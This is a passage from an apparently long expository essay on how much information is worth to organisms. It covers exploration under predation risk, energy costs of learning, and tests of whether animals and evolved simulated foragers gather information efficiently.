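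The gain can fall short of the bound when developing into the wrong form isn't fatal. For example, if the wet-year form leaves 5 offspring in wet years and 1 in dry years, it does as well as a mixture of 5/7 of the earlier wet specialist and 2/7 of the dry one. If the dry-year form leaves 1 offspring in wet years and 3 in dry years, it does as well as a mixture of 1/7 and 6/7. By mixing its two real forms, the plant can in effect bet any share from 1/7 to 5/7 on a wet year, but no share outside that range.

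The lineage reaches the bound if it can match its bets to the true probabilities both without the cue and after every signal the cue might give. The table covers the case where half of all years are wet.

| How often the cue is right | Mutual information (bits) | Extra doublings a year if the wrong form dies | Extra doublings a year if the wrong form survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
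| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A 70% cue moves the probability of a wet year to 0.7 or 0.3, both within the range of bets the plant can make. A 90% cue moves it to 0.9 or 0.1, which are outside that range. The plant then does best by putting all its seeds into one form, and it can't use all of the information in the cue.

*The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* uses a model of phages, viruses that infect bacteria, to estimate how many offspring a phage can give up for information and still benefit. A phage can lie dormant in its host or multiply and burst the cell. In the model, phages that adapted this choice to their surroundings outcompeted phages with the best fixed strategy when both released 15 new viruses per burst. This advantage shrank when the adaptive phages released fewer viruses, and they began to lose when the number fell below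 a threshold between 12 and 13. The information was therefore worth 2 to 3 of every 15 offspring.

The bound applies to cues that every member of the population receives alike, such as the first spring rain. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) found in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that when each individual senses its own signal, signals are worth more on average than their mutual information. Some individuals get a better signal by chance, and selection favours them. Exploring animals often collect their own information, so the bound applies better to a seed waiting for rain than to a bee learning the landscape around its hive.

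Field and Bonsall add that the bound holds only when fitness means the long-run growth rate of a lineage. It does not limit the value of information to a single forager when that value is measured in food. In the two-patch example, the same 0.88 bits are worth 13.5 units of food with ten days left and 148.5 with a hundred, before subtracting the 0.6 units lost to the trial.

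## How does danger change what is worth learning?

The forager in the two-patch example risks nothing worse than a day of poor feeding. Now suppose that a predator may be hiding in the second patch, and that the forager's first visit is fatal with probability d, before it has eaten anything. If it survives, the patch is safe from then on. Exploring is worthwhile only if

(1 − d)(6.5T − 2.1) > 5T,

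where T is again the number of days left. The table shows the highest chance of death the forager should accept. For comparison, it also shows how much extra food the forager should be willing to give up for the trial if the patch were safe.

| Days left | Extra food worth giving up | Chance of death worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 units | 8% |
| 10 | 12.9 units | 21% |
| 100 | 147.9 units | 23% |

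As a forager's remaining days increase, the amount of food it should give up to try the second patch rises without limit, but the chance of death it should accept levels off at about 23%. The forager can make up a fixed loss of food if it has enough days left, but death removes those days. A 1% chance of dying reduces its expected food by 0.6 units if it has ten days left and by 6.5 units if it has a hundred. In the long run, trying the second patch raises the expected yield from 5 to 6.5 units a day, so the trial is worthwhile only if the forager's chance of surviving it is at least 5/6.5, or 77%.

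Death is the clearest example of a trap, a state from which an agent cannot return to its earlier prospects. (Traps also limit what theorists can prove about artificial explorers.)

### Feeding where predators hunt

Much of the theory about food and danger concerns animals that already know how much of each a place holds. One well-known rule is to feed where the ratio of hazard (μ) to the rate of energy gain (g) is smallest. In *Habitat Selection Under Predation Hazard*, Gilliam and Fraser (1987) tested a model of this kind on minnows. They tried to predict how much more food or less danger would make a fish move to another habitat.

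The rule holds because an animal that needs G units of energy has to feed for G/g hours, so its chance of dying while it feeds is about μG/g. Suppose one patch provides 5 kilojoules an hour with a hazard of 0.1% an hour, and another provides 10 kilojoules an hour with a hazard of 0.3%. To gain 100 kilojoules, the animal needs 20 hours in the first patch, with a 2% chance of death, or 10 hours in the second, with a 3% chance. It should stay in the first patch unless the second provides more than 15 kilojoules an hour. The ratio works like risk efficiency, with energy in place of information.

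*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reports that the rule has accurately predicted where juvenile fish of several species feed. The rule assumes that the animal gains energy wherever it feeds and cannot reproduce in the meantime. It can fail when there is a deadline, such as the start of winter, presumably because an animal in the safest patch may not grow fast enough to meet it.

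The rule also ignores how much energy the animal already has. Krivan and Vrkoc (2000), in *Patch Choice under Predation Hazard*, derived a more general one. Let F(s) be the number of offspring that an animal with energy reserve s can expect, and F′(s) the increase in that number for each extra unit of energy. The animal should choose the patch with the highest value of

F′(s) × g − F(s) × μ.

The first term is what the animal gains by feeding. The second is its expected loss from predation, which is the hazard multiplied by the value of its expected future life.

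In the simplest case, F(s) equals s and the formula becomes g − sμ. In one of Krivan and Vrkoc's examples, the safer patch has a g of 1 and a μ of 0.3, in arbitrary units, and the richer patch has a g of 2 and a μ of 1. The richer patch is better for an animal with a reserve of 1, by 1 to 0.7, but the safer patch is better when the reserve is 2, by 0.4 to 0. A hungry animal should accept the greater danger of the richer patch because it has less to lose, then switch to the safer patch when its reserve reaches about 1.43.

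If the safer place is a refuge with no food, the animal has to keep going out. Suppose it loses 0.5 units of energy per hour in the refuge and gains 2 per hour outside. In the long run it spends 20% of its time outside, however dangerous that is. But the reserve it maintains falls by half if the danger outside doubles. So if animals at two sites feed for the same share of the day, a biologist can't conclude that the sites are equally dangerous.

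In Krivan and Vrkoc's model, animals know everything about both patches and consider only the immediate future. Real animals switch between patches less abruptly than the model predicts.

Well-provisioned animals tend to avoid danger, a tendency biologists call asset protection. Reinhardt (2002) explains in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* that, under this principle, animals should become more cautious as they build up assets that contribute to their fitness, but should generally accept more danger later in the feeding season.

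A change to the two-patch example shows why timing matters. Suppose the forager already knows that the second patch yields 10 units a day, but every visit there is fatal with probability d. Food counts as soon as the forager eats it. With n days left, feeding in the dangerous patch every day gives an expected total of

10[(1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)ⁿ].

If the forager instead feeds safely today and starts going to the dangerous patch tomorrow, it gains 5 units and loses the last term of the sum. It should therefore go today only if (1 − d)ⁿ is more than ½. On its last day it should accept up to a 50% chance of death, but only 29% with two days left and 7% with ten days left.

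A long future makes a forager more willing to take a single risk to find a better patch, since it can use what it learns for longer, but less willing to take a risk that it would have to repeat for each meal.

A forager can also learn how dangerous a place is by surviving there. In Nonacs's simulations, a predator lies in wait in some patches. The longer a forager has been in a patch without meeting it, the less likely it is that the predator is there. The forager's chance of dying is 10% in the first time period and falls to 1.4% by the eleventh. If it leaves at that point, it has a 5% chance of dying on the way and then a 10% chance in its first period in the next patch, or 14.5% in all.

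Foragers that took their own condition and these dangers into account stayed longer in each patch than either the μ/g rule or a simple rule for maximising food intake predicts. Real animals also seem to stay longer than they would if they cared only about food. Overstaying was the more common error in 19 of the 26 quantitative studies Nonacs reviewed. Predators may be one reason, but animals may also be looking for mates or caring for young while they feed.

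### Do hungry animals explore more?

Another argument is that well-fed animals should take more risks, because they may be stronger or faster and so more likely to survive an encounter with a predator. In the meta-analysis *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2021) compared this idea with asset protection. Poorly nourished animals took more risks on average, including in tests of exploration and responses to new things, but the results varied widely between studies.

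In *Energy state affects exploratory behavior of tree sparrows in a group context*, Lee, Kuo and Chu (2016) tested how hunger affects exploration. They caught wild sparrows in Taiwan and, the next morning, released them four at a time into an aviary the birds had never seen. Two birds in each group had gone without food for about 13 hours, and the other two had been free to eat. The researchers had hidden 50 grains of chicken feed under small piles of sand, either in two large patches or in ten small ones. They ran 42 sessions with 168 birds.

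The sparrows always flew to cover first, and on average 10 to 14 minutes passed before one landed on the ground. A fasted bird was the first to leave cover in 36 of the 42 sessions, compared with about 21 expected by chance. In nearly half the sessions, the first explorer made its first trip alone.

Fasted birds spent more time on the ground than fed birds, both before and after a bird found food. When the food was in ten patches, fasted birds ate an average of 15.1 grains each, compared with 9.0 for fed birds. When it was in two patches, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, probably because more birds could share each discovery.

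The fasted birds got more food by spending longer exposed on the ground. They did not find significantly more food per second there. They were therefore no more risk-efficient than the fed birds, and may have been less so, since the fed birds let others go first.

No predator was present, and Lee and colleagues did not vary the danger. They inferred that the birds found the aviary threatening, partly because the first explorers hopped along the walls, and anxious rodents also keep close to walls. Hunger also makes food more valuable, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from a greater willingness to face danger.

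*Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) describes an experiment on mice that added a visible threat. Researchers trained mice to collect drops of a nutritional drink some distance from a shelter, then fed half of them and left the others hungry. Later they introduced a "monster", which charged with loud noise and movement whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line. It could not reach the mice or stop them from getting the drink. The fed mice collected almost nothing once the monster appeared, while the hungry mice collected more.

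Hungry mice had also collected more drops before the monster appeared, so part of the difference again came from appetite. It is harder to explain by appetite why the fed mice almost completely stopped, because they had been collecting drops until then. But all the mice already knew where the drink was, so the result is better evidence about feeding under threat than about exploration.

Psychologists have designed similar tasks for people. In *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts* (2026), 29 volunteers played a game in which they had to keep their life points above zero in an environment with predators. Waiting used one point, and an unsuccessful search for food used two. Coloured dots showed players their chances of finding food, so this task too is better suited to studying how people weigh hunger against danger than how they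 explore.

### A fly that can starve or be killed

Fruit flies that form long-term memories die sooner when they have no food or water, and starved flies stop forming long-term memories of danger. Jiang and colleagues built a model to find out when learning helps a fly live longer. Each simulated fly encounters an odour every day and either approaches it, which is dangerous, or avoids it. The fly aims to live as long as possible, and it can die in two ways.

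Its starvation hazard depends on its energy reserve M, which ranges from 0 to 1:

h = e^(−3.9M).

A fly with a full energy reserve faces a 2% hazard of death each day, which matches the roughly 50-day lifespan of a well-fed fly. With half a reserve, the hazard is 14%. Losing a tenth of the full reserve multiplies the hazard by about 1.5 at any level, so the same loss adds much more danger for a hungry fly. It raises the hazard from 14% to 21% at half a reserve, compared with 2% to 3% at a full reserve.

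The other hazard comes from the odour. If approaching it kills the fly with probability hₛ, the fly's total hazard that day is

1 − (1 − hₛ)(1 − h).

A fly that avoids the odour faces only the starvation hazard. At first, a fly approaches the odour about half the time. Each bad experience weakens its tendency to approach by an amount that depends on how much worse the outcome was than the fly expected. The choice is always partly random, so even a trained fly sometimes approaches.

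The fly can store what it learns in two ways. Anaesthesia-resistant memory uses no energy in the model, but only about a third of it remains the next day. Long-term memory doesn't fade, but forming it uses energy from the fly's reserve. Jiang and colleagues tried two assumptions about how much. In one, the energy used is proportional to how much the memory changes, so later lessons use less. In the other, every change, however small, uses a tenth of a full reserve.

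In one simulation, the flies started with half their energy reserve and the odour had a hazard of 20%. Flies that used only the fading memory never avoided the odour more than 70% of the time, but they lived for 5.6 days on average. Flies that used only long-term memory avoided it almost perfectly after about four days, but lived for only 4.4 days because learning used energy they needed to avoid starving. If every memory change used the same amount of energy, they lived for 2.4 days.

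Long-term memory became the better choice when the fly started with a larger energy reserve, provided that small changes used little energy. The more dangerous the odour, the smaller the reserve needed. Gaining some energy every day also favoured long-term memory. If the fly was losing energy every day, forming long-term memories only made it die sooner.

Jiang and colleagues then let the flies switch between the two kinds of memory. A fly formed a long-term memory only when

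c₁M + c₂|ΔR| > 1,

where ΔR is the difference between the harm the fly expected and the harm it met. The best values were about 1.01 for c₁ and 1.76 for c₂. With these, a fly that meets exactly what it expected forms a long-term memory only if its reserve is 99% full. If it meets an unexpected hazard of 20%, a reserve of 64% is enough. The rule therefore saves energy for lessons that are both affordable and new.

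Flies that switched between the two kinds of memory lived longer than flies restricted to one kind, at every level of danger tested. The same two values worked almost as well as values tuned separately for each level, so a fly would not need to know in advance how dangerous its surroundings were.

The model also explains why an animal should give less weight to the distant future. Programmers usually choose the discount rate in a learning algorithm, but here it follows from the chance of dying. If a fly has a constant daily hazard h, its chance of being alive in t days is (1 − h)ᵗ, so a danger t days away matters (1 − h)ᵗ times as much as the same danger today. At a hazard of 10% a day, a danger ten days away shortens the fly's expected life 35% as much as it would today, and at 20% a day, 11% as much. The Gittins index calculation in the previous section made the same assumption when it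 gave each day a constant chance of being the last.

A hungry fly is more likely to die soon, so it discounts the future more steeply and lasting knowledge is worth less to it. The sparrows explored more when they were hungry, but they were looking for food, which would reduce their chance of starving. The flies were using energy to learn about a different danger, which made starvation more likely.

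The model predicts that flies should form long-term memories of food mainly when they have plenty of energy, but real flies do so when they are hungry. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long-term memory may have another drawback that the model leaves out. They also assumed the shape of the starvation curve, because they knew of no experiment that had measured it. They measured success by average lifespan, although selection depends on the number of offspring.

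### Why signs of safety can be worth more than signs of danger

Animals also use cues to judge how dangerous a place is at the moment. *Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues* (Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) argues that cues indicating safety are often more useful than cues that reveal a predator.

In Luttbeg and colleagues' model, an animal feeds for 20 time steps and decides at each step how much effort to put into finding food. More effort makes it more likely to find food, but also more likely to die. The food counts only if the animal is still alive at the end. The risk ranges from 0 to 1 and changes from time to time, and the animal estimates it from cues. They use "danger cue" for a cue that is precise when the risk is high and vague when it is low, and "safety cue" for one that is precise when the risk is low.

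Animals that paid attention only to safety cues did best in most versions of the model. Halfway through, the best response to any estimated risk above 0.4 was to hide and not feed. An animal that already thinks the risk is 0.6 gains nothing by learning that it is really 0.8, because it will hide either way. At lower levels of risk, the best amount of effort varies a great deal, so precise information changes what the animal does. The greater the danger, the more situations in which the animal will hide regardless of what it learns.

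The advantage of safety cues was larger when predators were more dangerous. It almost disappeared when food counted as soon as the animal ate it, because the animal then had no accumulated food to protect and kept feeding at higher levels of risk. Luttbeg and colleagues expect danger cues to be more useful when an animal is likely to starve, because such an animal will feed at most levels of risk and needs to know when to stop.

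Some animals seem to respond to signs of safety. Luttbeg and colleagues cite an experiment in which crabs ate fewer clams than in silence when they heard predatory fish, and more when they heard snapping shrimp feeding. But few researchers have measured how precisely such cues track risk, so it is uncertain how many real cues fit either definition.

### Mistaken beliefs about a new place

An animal in a new environment has to start with an estimate of how good the environment is, and that estimate may be wrong. *The Glass is Half-Full* simulated foragers and found that optimism about the food supply often helped them in the long run. Optimistic foragers also corrected their mistakes faster than pessimistic ones, because they visited more patches and so had more chances to revise their estimates. Among foragers that could learn but couldn't remember where patches were, those whose initial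 estimate was 75% too high ate the least at first but soon caught up. Those whose estimate was 75% too low did poorly for much longer.

The paper argues that adding predators to these simulations would have an effect like moving the patches further apart, as long as the danger rose in proportion to travelling time. Optimism would take longer to become worthwhile. That may be true of small dangers, but in the two-patch example, no amount of time makes up for a chance of death above 23%.

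*Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* (2026) includes predators in a model of foragers with optimistic starting estimates. Exploring foragers are less vigilant, but the added danger can be fairly small if they explore thoroughly at the start and then feed by habit.

An animal that overestimates danger may never discover its mistake, whereas one that overestimates food goes to look and finds out that it was wrong. Suppose the two-patch forager believes that the first visit has a 30% chance of killing it, when the true figure is 1%. It will never go, however long it has left, so it will never learn the true risk. Excessive caution may still be safer. Lee and colleagues cite a theoretical prediction that animals that underestimate hazards die at a higher rate than those that overestimate them.

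Some mice appear to get stuck in this way. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) analyses an experiment in which Akiti and colleagues placed a harmless new object in an arena that 26 mice already knew. All the mice first approached the object cautiously, keeping their tails behind their noses. Seventeen later approached more confidently and let their tails come closer to the object than their noses. Shen and Dayan class 12 of these as brave, because they visited the object intensively and then lost interest, and five as intermediate. The other nine, classed as timid, never approached confidently during the experiment.

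Shen and Dayan explain these differences with a model in which each mouse believes that a predator might detect it near the object, and that this becomes more likely the longer it stays. Each time it visits and nothing happens, it lowers its estimate of the danger, so it can stay longer next time. Its curiosity also runs down while it is at the object and slowly recovers while it is away.

Brave and timid mice started with fairly similar estimates of the danger of a short visit, averaging 0.22 and 0.28. They differed more in how dangerous they expected longer visits to be and in how readily they revised their estimates. The timid mice made only short visits, which told them little about longer ones, and their curiosity ran out before they had learned that the object was safe. The model predicts that they would eventually approach with confidence, but this could take a very long time, and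 the experiment was too short to test the prediction.

The model gives the mice a second possible reason for caution. A mouse may judge its options by the average of only the worst outcomes, and not by the average of all of them. Shen and Dayan could not tell from the mice's behaviour whether a particular mouse expected more danger or gave more weight to bad outcomes. Differences in expectations alone could account for all the mice, while differences in the weighting of bad outcomes could not. (The model doesn't fit every detail. A few mice made shorter visits as time went on, which it doesn't allow.)

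Experience with the object clearly changed how mice behaved. Of nine other mice that already knew the object but met it in a new arena, eight behaved like the brave mice and one was intermediate. In the model, these mice expected less danger but were also less curious about the object.

Mice can learn quickly that some apparent threats are harmless. *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* (2026) describes earlier experiments with a dark disc that expands overhead like an approaching bird of prey. Mice usually run from it at first but soon learn that nothing happens. One possible reason for the contrast with the timid mice is that experimenters present the disc to the mouse, whereas a mouse has to approach an object on the ground to learn that it is harmless.

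## Do evolved explorers gather information efficiently?

The timid mice may have explored as well as any animal could that expected so much danger. To judge whether an animal gathers information efficiently, researchers have to compare its behaviour with either an optimum, which is the best any explorer could do in that situation, or a baseline it ought to beat, such as a random search. An animal can easily beat a random search and still be far from the optimum. Either comparison also has to account for the energy the animal uses and the danger it faces. An animal that learns twice as fast by using five times the energy isn't efficient in any sense that natural selection would favour.

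### Choosing between two feeding sites

Suppose a great tit can feed at two sites. One provides food on 40% of tries and the other on 10%, but the bird doesn't know which is which. It tries each site n times, then commits to the one that has paid more often, choosing at random if they are level. If it has N tries in all, it can expect

0.5n + (N − 2n)(0.1 + 0.3P)

rewards, where P is the probability that it commits to the better site. More sampling raises P but leaves fewer tries in which to use the answer.

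| Tries at each site before committing | Expected rewards from 20 tries | Expected rewards from 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 34.9 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 35.7 |

The best plan is to try each site three times if the bird has 20 tries and nine times if it has 100. A bird that sampled efficiently should therefore sample for longer when it has more time left. (It could do a little better still by stopping early whenever one site pulled clearly ahead.)

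Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor published a test of this kind in *Nature* in 1978, and Kacelnik extended the work in *Studies of foraging behaviour and time budgeting in Great Tits (Parus major)* (1979). Captive birds could get food at two places, each of which released it after an unpredictable number of responses. Kacelnik calculated the best balance between exploring and exploiting for sessions of limited length, assuming that a bird would sample both places equally before choosing one. The birds came close to the calculated behaviour.

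Kacelnik also asked whether the birds were maximising their chance of a reward on the next try or their total reward over the whole period. The two aims conflict when conditions can change, and the birds' behaviour fitted the second better. This is good evidence that great tits will give up some immediate rewards for information that helps them get more later. But the birds were in an aviary, where sampling the worse site meant little more than missing some food. The experiment didn't test whether they would also sample efficiently if sampling were dangerous.

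Wild great tits seem to time their exploration partly to avoid danger. *Early bird catches the worm...for dinner* (2013) describes a study in which Oxford researchers put radio tags on over 2,000 birds, including great and blue tits, and recorded when they found 101 feeders in a wood. The researchers moved 36 of the feeders around during the day. The birds looked for food in the morning but came back to eat it in the late afternoon. The researchers suggest that this helps a bird avoid predators by day without starving overnight, presumably because a bird that has eaten little is lighter and escapes faster. If so, the birds separate learning where food is from eating it, and do each when it is least dangerous. However, the researchers inferred this from the timing and did not compare the birds with a calculated optimum.

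The optimal amount of exploration is hard to calculate in the wild because nobody knows what the animals expect. In *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, researchers emptied feeders that great tits had been visiting about 12 times a day in summer. The birds still checked them 3.7 times a day on average, mostly on the first day. Birds that scored higher for exploratory behaviour checked less often. Checking an empty feeder is worthwhile if the food is likely to come back, so researchers can't say whether 3.7 checks a day were too many or too few without knowing how likely the birds thought the food was to return.

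Great tits can also be slow to use what they learn. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, changed the relative numbers of different camouflaged prey without warning. The birds' readiness to attack shifted in the right direction, but late. Their behaviour suited the average conditions over several hours, including part of the previous day. This lag is inefficient if the change is permanent, but sensible if most changes are brief.

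### People, other animals and a slime mould

In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014), Robert Wilson and colleagues tested how people respond to the time horizon. Volunteers chose between two slot machines that paid different numbers of points. The experimenters dictated the first four choices in each game, so that a player saw either two results from each machine or three from one machine and one from the other. The player then made either one free choice or six.

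Information is worth more to a player with more choices left, as it was for the two-patch forager. Wilson and colleagues therefore compared the first free choice in the two kinds of game, when players had the same information and differed only in how many choices they had left. People with six choices picked the less familiar machine more often. They also chose more randomly, which is another, cruder way to explore.

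The experiment shows that people explore more when information is worth more, but not that they explore the right amount. A perfect player wouldn't need to choose at random.

Another test is to look for the mistakes that an efficient learner should make. Suppose an animal feeds in two patches, one rich and one poor, and has to estimate how much food is left in each. If it uses Bayes' rule, it combines what it finds with what patches are usually like, so it will underestimate an unusually rich patch and leave too soon, and overestimate a poor one and stay too long. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* reports this pattern in four species of birds and five of mammals, including chimpanzees. All of them put more effort into the richer patch, but the extra effort was smaller than the difference in food justified.

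An animal that knew exactly how much food each patch held would do better than these animals did, but they may still have made good use of the information they had. A study should therefore specify whether its optimum assumes full knowledge or only what an animal could have learned.

Researchers gave a version of the two-site problem to *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould with no brain or nerves. It is a single large cell that can extend towards both options at once and then withdraw from one. *Thoughts from the forest floor* recounts that it compared the options, combined the results of several samples, and took account of both how often food appeared and how much there was. *Decision-making without a brain* tested ten rules to see which best predicted the slime mould's movements. The simplest was to keep going in the same direction, and the most demanding was the Gittins index, the optimal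 rule for this kind of problem.

A rule can predict an organism's movements well without gathering information efficiently. To find out whether the organism is efficient, researchers have to test both how accurately the rule predicts its movements and how efficiently the rule gathers information. They are also less likely to mistake a rough resemblance for a precise match if they compare many rules.

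### Small movements that gather information

The glass knifefish, like the black ghost knifefish, senses its surroundings with a weak electric field. It stays inside a shelter during the day, and if the shelter sways in the current, the fish swims back and forth with it. It also makes extra movements that don't seem to help it stay inside.

Chen, Murphey and MacIver (2020), in *Tuning movement for sensing in an uncertain world*, argue that these movements gather information. They call their theory energy-constrained proportional betting. A simulated animal that follows it takes these steps:

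1. It gives each place where its target might be a probability.
2. It works out how much information it could expect to gain by sensing from each position.
3. It plans a short path that divides its time among positions in proportion to that information, as far as energy allows.
4. It follows the path, updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and plans again.

The third step means choosing the path with the lowest value of

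J = λℰ + R∫½a(t)² dt.

ℰ measures how far the time spent at each position departs from the proportions in step 3. The integral represents the energy used, where a(t) is the force that moves the animal at time t. The weights λ and R set how much ℰ and the energy term matter, respectively. The animal would never move if λ were zero, and nothing would limit its movement if R were zero.

Under infotaxis, which Vergassola and colleagues proposed in 2007, a searcher moves at each step to wherever it expects to gain the most information. If the expected gains at three positions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, an infotactic searcher goes to the first, whereas a proportional bettor with unlimited energy spends 50% of its time at the first, 30% at the second and 20% at the third.

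The most informative positions are usually off to either side of the target, where the signal changes quickly, so a reading shows the target's position more precisely. Directly over the target, the signal is strongest but hardly changes if the target shifts a little. A proportional bettor therefore tends to swing from one side to the other. When the signal is weak, the target could be in more places, so the informative positions spread out and the swings should get wider.

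To test this, Chen and colleagues used a motor to move a shelter back and forth in the dark and recorded how three fish followed it. In 11 of 21 trials, they jammed the fish's electric sense. In those trials the fish swam farther relative to the shelter's movement, as the theory predicts, and used about four times as much mechanical energy.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed experiments on three other animals. Moles tracked a smell less directly when experimenters had blocked one nostril or crossed the air supply to the two nostrils. Cockroaches with shortened antennae wandered more on the way to a smell. Hawkmoths feeding from a moving artificial flower made larger movements at some frequencies in dim light. Simulations of proportional betting reproduced the increase in movement in all four species. Simulated fish using infotaxis pursued smoothly, with almost no extra movement, and simulated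 moles and cockroaches using it stopped moving when the signal was weak.

That comparison may be unfair to infotaxis. Chen and colleagues adapted it to movement along a line, where the only options at each step were to go left, go right or stay. Vergassola and colleagues designed it for finding the source of a smell that the wind has broken up into patches, and in their simulations it produced zigzag paths like those of moths.

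In principle, proportional betting has an advantage when a searcher may be wrong about its surroundings, because it keeps the searcher checking other places, whereas an infotactic searcher can get stuck at a false target. The strategy resembles that of the desert plant that divides its seeds between wet and dry years. But the extra checking takes time and energy, and Chen and colleagues accept that going straight for the most information works well when there is one target, a strong signal and little chance of error.

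Their simulations also tested filtering the extra movement out of a fish's path. The average tracking error rose from about 50% to 75% of the distance the shelter moved to either side, while the energy used fell from about 30 times what was needed to follow the shelter exactly to less than 5 times. The extra movement therefore helps the fish track the shelter, but each further gain in accuracy takes more energy.

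Nobody has measured how much a more accurate position estimate is worth to a knifefish, so this experiment can't show that the fish uses the right amount of energy. The energy term also doesn't represent any particular animal's metabolism. Chen and colleagues chose its weight, and several other settings, to match the fish. They used the same settings for the moles and cockroaches, which makes those results a stricter test, but changed two for the moths. Raising the weight on energy tenfold relative to information reduces the simulated fish's movement from about 2.5 times the shelter's to about 1.5 times. The prediction that animals move more when signals are weak is therefore better supported than any claim about exactly how much they should move.

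### How much better than a blind search?

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure that doesn't need a calculated optimum. They compare an organism with a blind search, which chooses at random among all the moves open to the organism:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

Each τ is the expected energy, time or other quantity needed to reach the goal, measured in the same units for both searches. If K is 0, the organism does no better than chance. If K is 2, the blind search needs 100 times as much as the organism.

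The first example is an amoeba that crawls 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, towards the source of a chemical. A randomly moving cell would need roughly L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how quickly the cell spreads out. If D is between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute, that is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for the random walk, L²/2D, halves the randomly moving cell's time and lowers K by 0.3, but the amoeba is still at least 75 times faster.

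The second example is much less secure. Barium chloride destroys the heads of planarian flatworms, but in about 37 days they can grow new heads that tolerate it. Roughly 2,700 gene transcripts are either more active or less active in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right ten of these to change together, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. That is about 10²¹ times longer than 37 days, so K is about 21.

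The assumption about ten genes accounts for nearly all of this. The table repeats the calculation with other numbers.

| Transcripts that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would hardly do better than chance. K would also fall if many different combinations worked, to about 15 if a million of the possible combinations succeeded and to around zero if one in every million did. Other assumptions would raise K. The calculation limits the blind search to 2,700 transcripts, and if the search had to pick ten from all 138,026 of the worm's known coding sequences, K would be about 38.

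Chis-Ciure and Levin say themselves that K is "only as good as the null model", and they see it as an advantage that researchers have to state their assumptions. They also expect the objection that organisms obviously beat a blind search. Their answer is that a number lets researchers compare organisms and test the claim. That is fair when the baseline rests on measurements, as it does for the amoeba. But even there, a high K mainly shows that following a chemical trail beats wandering at random. It can't show that the amoeba follows the trail well. For that, a researcher would need a stronger baseline, such as the best path possible with equally noisy senses. (ARC-AGI-3 uses a human baseline.)

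Both examples also count only time. Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition allows for energy, and they note that organisms have to balance energy, time and risk, but neither calculation includes the chance of dying during the search.

### Evolution in a computer

Researchers who simulate evolution can control how much energy their agents use and test the effects of changing it. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) evolved small artificial neural networks that controlled foragers on a 20-by-20 grid. The foragers had to eat food of some colours and avoid poison of others. In some versions, the colours changed up to three times during each 100-step episode, like the seasons.

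Each generation had 150 foragers, which practised for 1,000 episodes before the researchers scored them. Offspring inherited the structure and starting settings of their parents' networks, but not what the parents had learned. In half of the experiments, a forager lost energy in proportion to the size of its network, and a network of the original size used the equivalent of one food item per episode.

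After 400 generations, networks were smaller in every environment with the charge for size than without it, and the amount the foragers ate did not differ significantly. With the charge, networks were also smaller in environments with four seasons than in those with one or two. Without it, the number of seasons made no significant difference to network size.

Heesom-Green and colleagues think that changing seasons reduced the foragers' food intake, which left less energy to support a large network. That doesn't quite fit their set-up, because low energy never shortened a forager's life or stopped it from acting. A simpler explanation is that in a harder environment, a larger network found too little extra food to offset the penalty for its size. Either way, the experiment supports the idea that selection reduces an ability that uses a lot of energy when a version that uses less does about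 as well. However, the experiment measured network size and food eaten, not how efficiently the foragers explored.

Bhandari, Yazidi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary foraging in grids*, looked at movement directly. Their foragers searched for food that didn't grow back, and each inherited lists of step lengths, speeds and turns. Fitness was the product of two fractions:

F = E/(E + Q) × N/(N + R).

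A forager's score is E/(E + Q) × N/(N + R), where E is the energy gained from food, Q is the energy used to move, N is the number of different sites visited and R is the number of return visits. A forager that gained as much energy as it used, and returned to an old site on one visit in ten, would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Over 1,500 generations, the foragers came to rely on short steps with an occasional long move.

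This formula rewards foragers for covering new ground as well as for feeding, so efficient coverage would prove little. Bhandari and colleagues therefore repeated the evolution with only the energy term. Coverage scores were between 94.7% and 100.1% of their earlier values, depending on how the food was distributed. This suggests that selection for energy alone can produce efficient coverage, since returning to places where the food is gone wastes energy.

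But high coverage was easy to achieve. The grid had 253,009 sites and each forager made 8,000 moves, so a forager that landed on sites at random would find a new one about 98% of the time. The evolved foragers scored between 78% and 94%. They had to evolve a way of finding food without moving far, and their high coverage may have been partly a side effect of the large grid. Bhandari and colleagues ran the comparison only once for each version of the formula, and they don't claim the evolved foragers search better than others.

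The foragers also had no memory. Half the time they headed for the nearest food they could sense, or in a random direction if they sensed none. The rest of the time they followed their inherited turns. Because they could not learn about the landscape they covered, the simulation is more about efficient search than efficient information gain.

### Explaining behaviour after the fact

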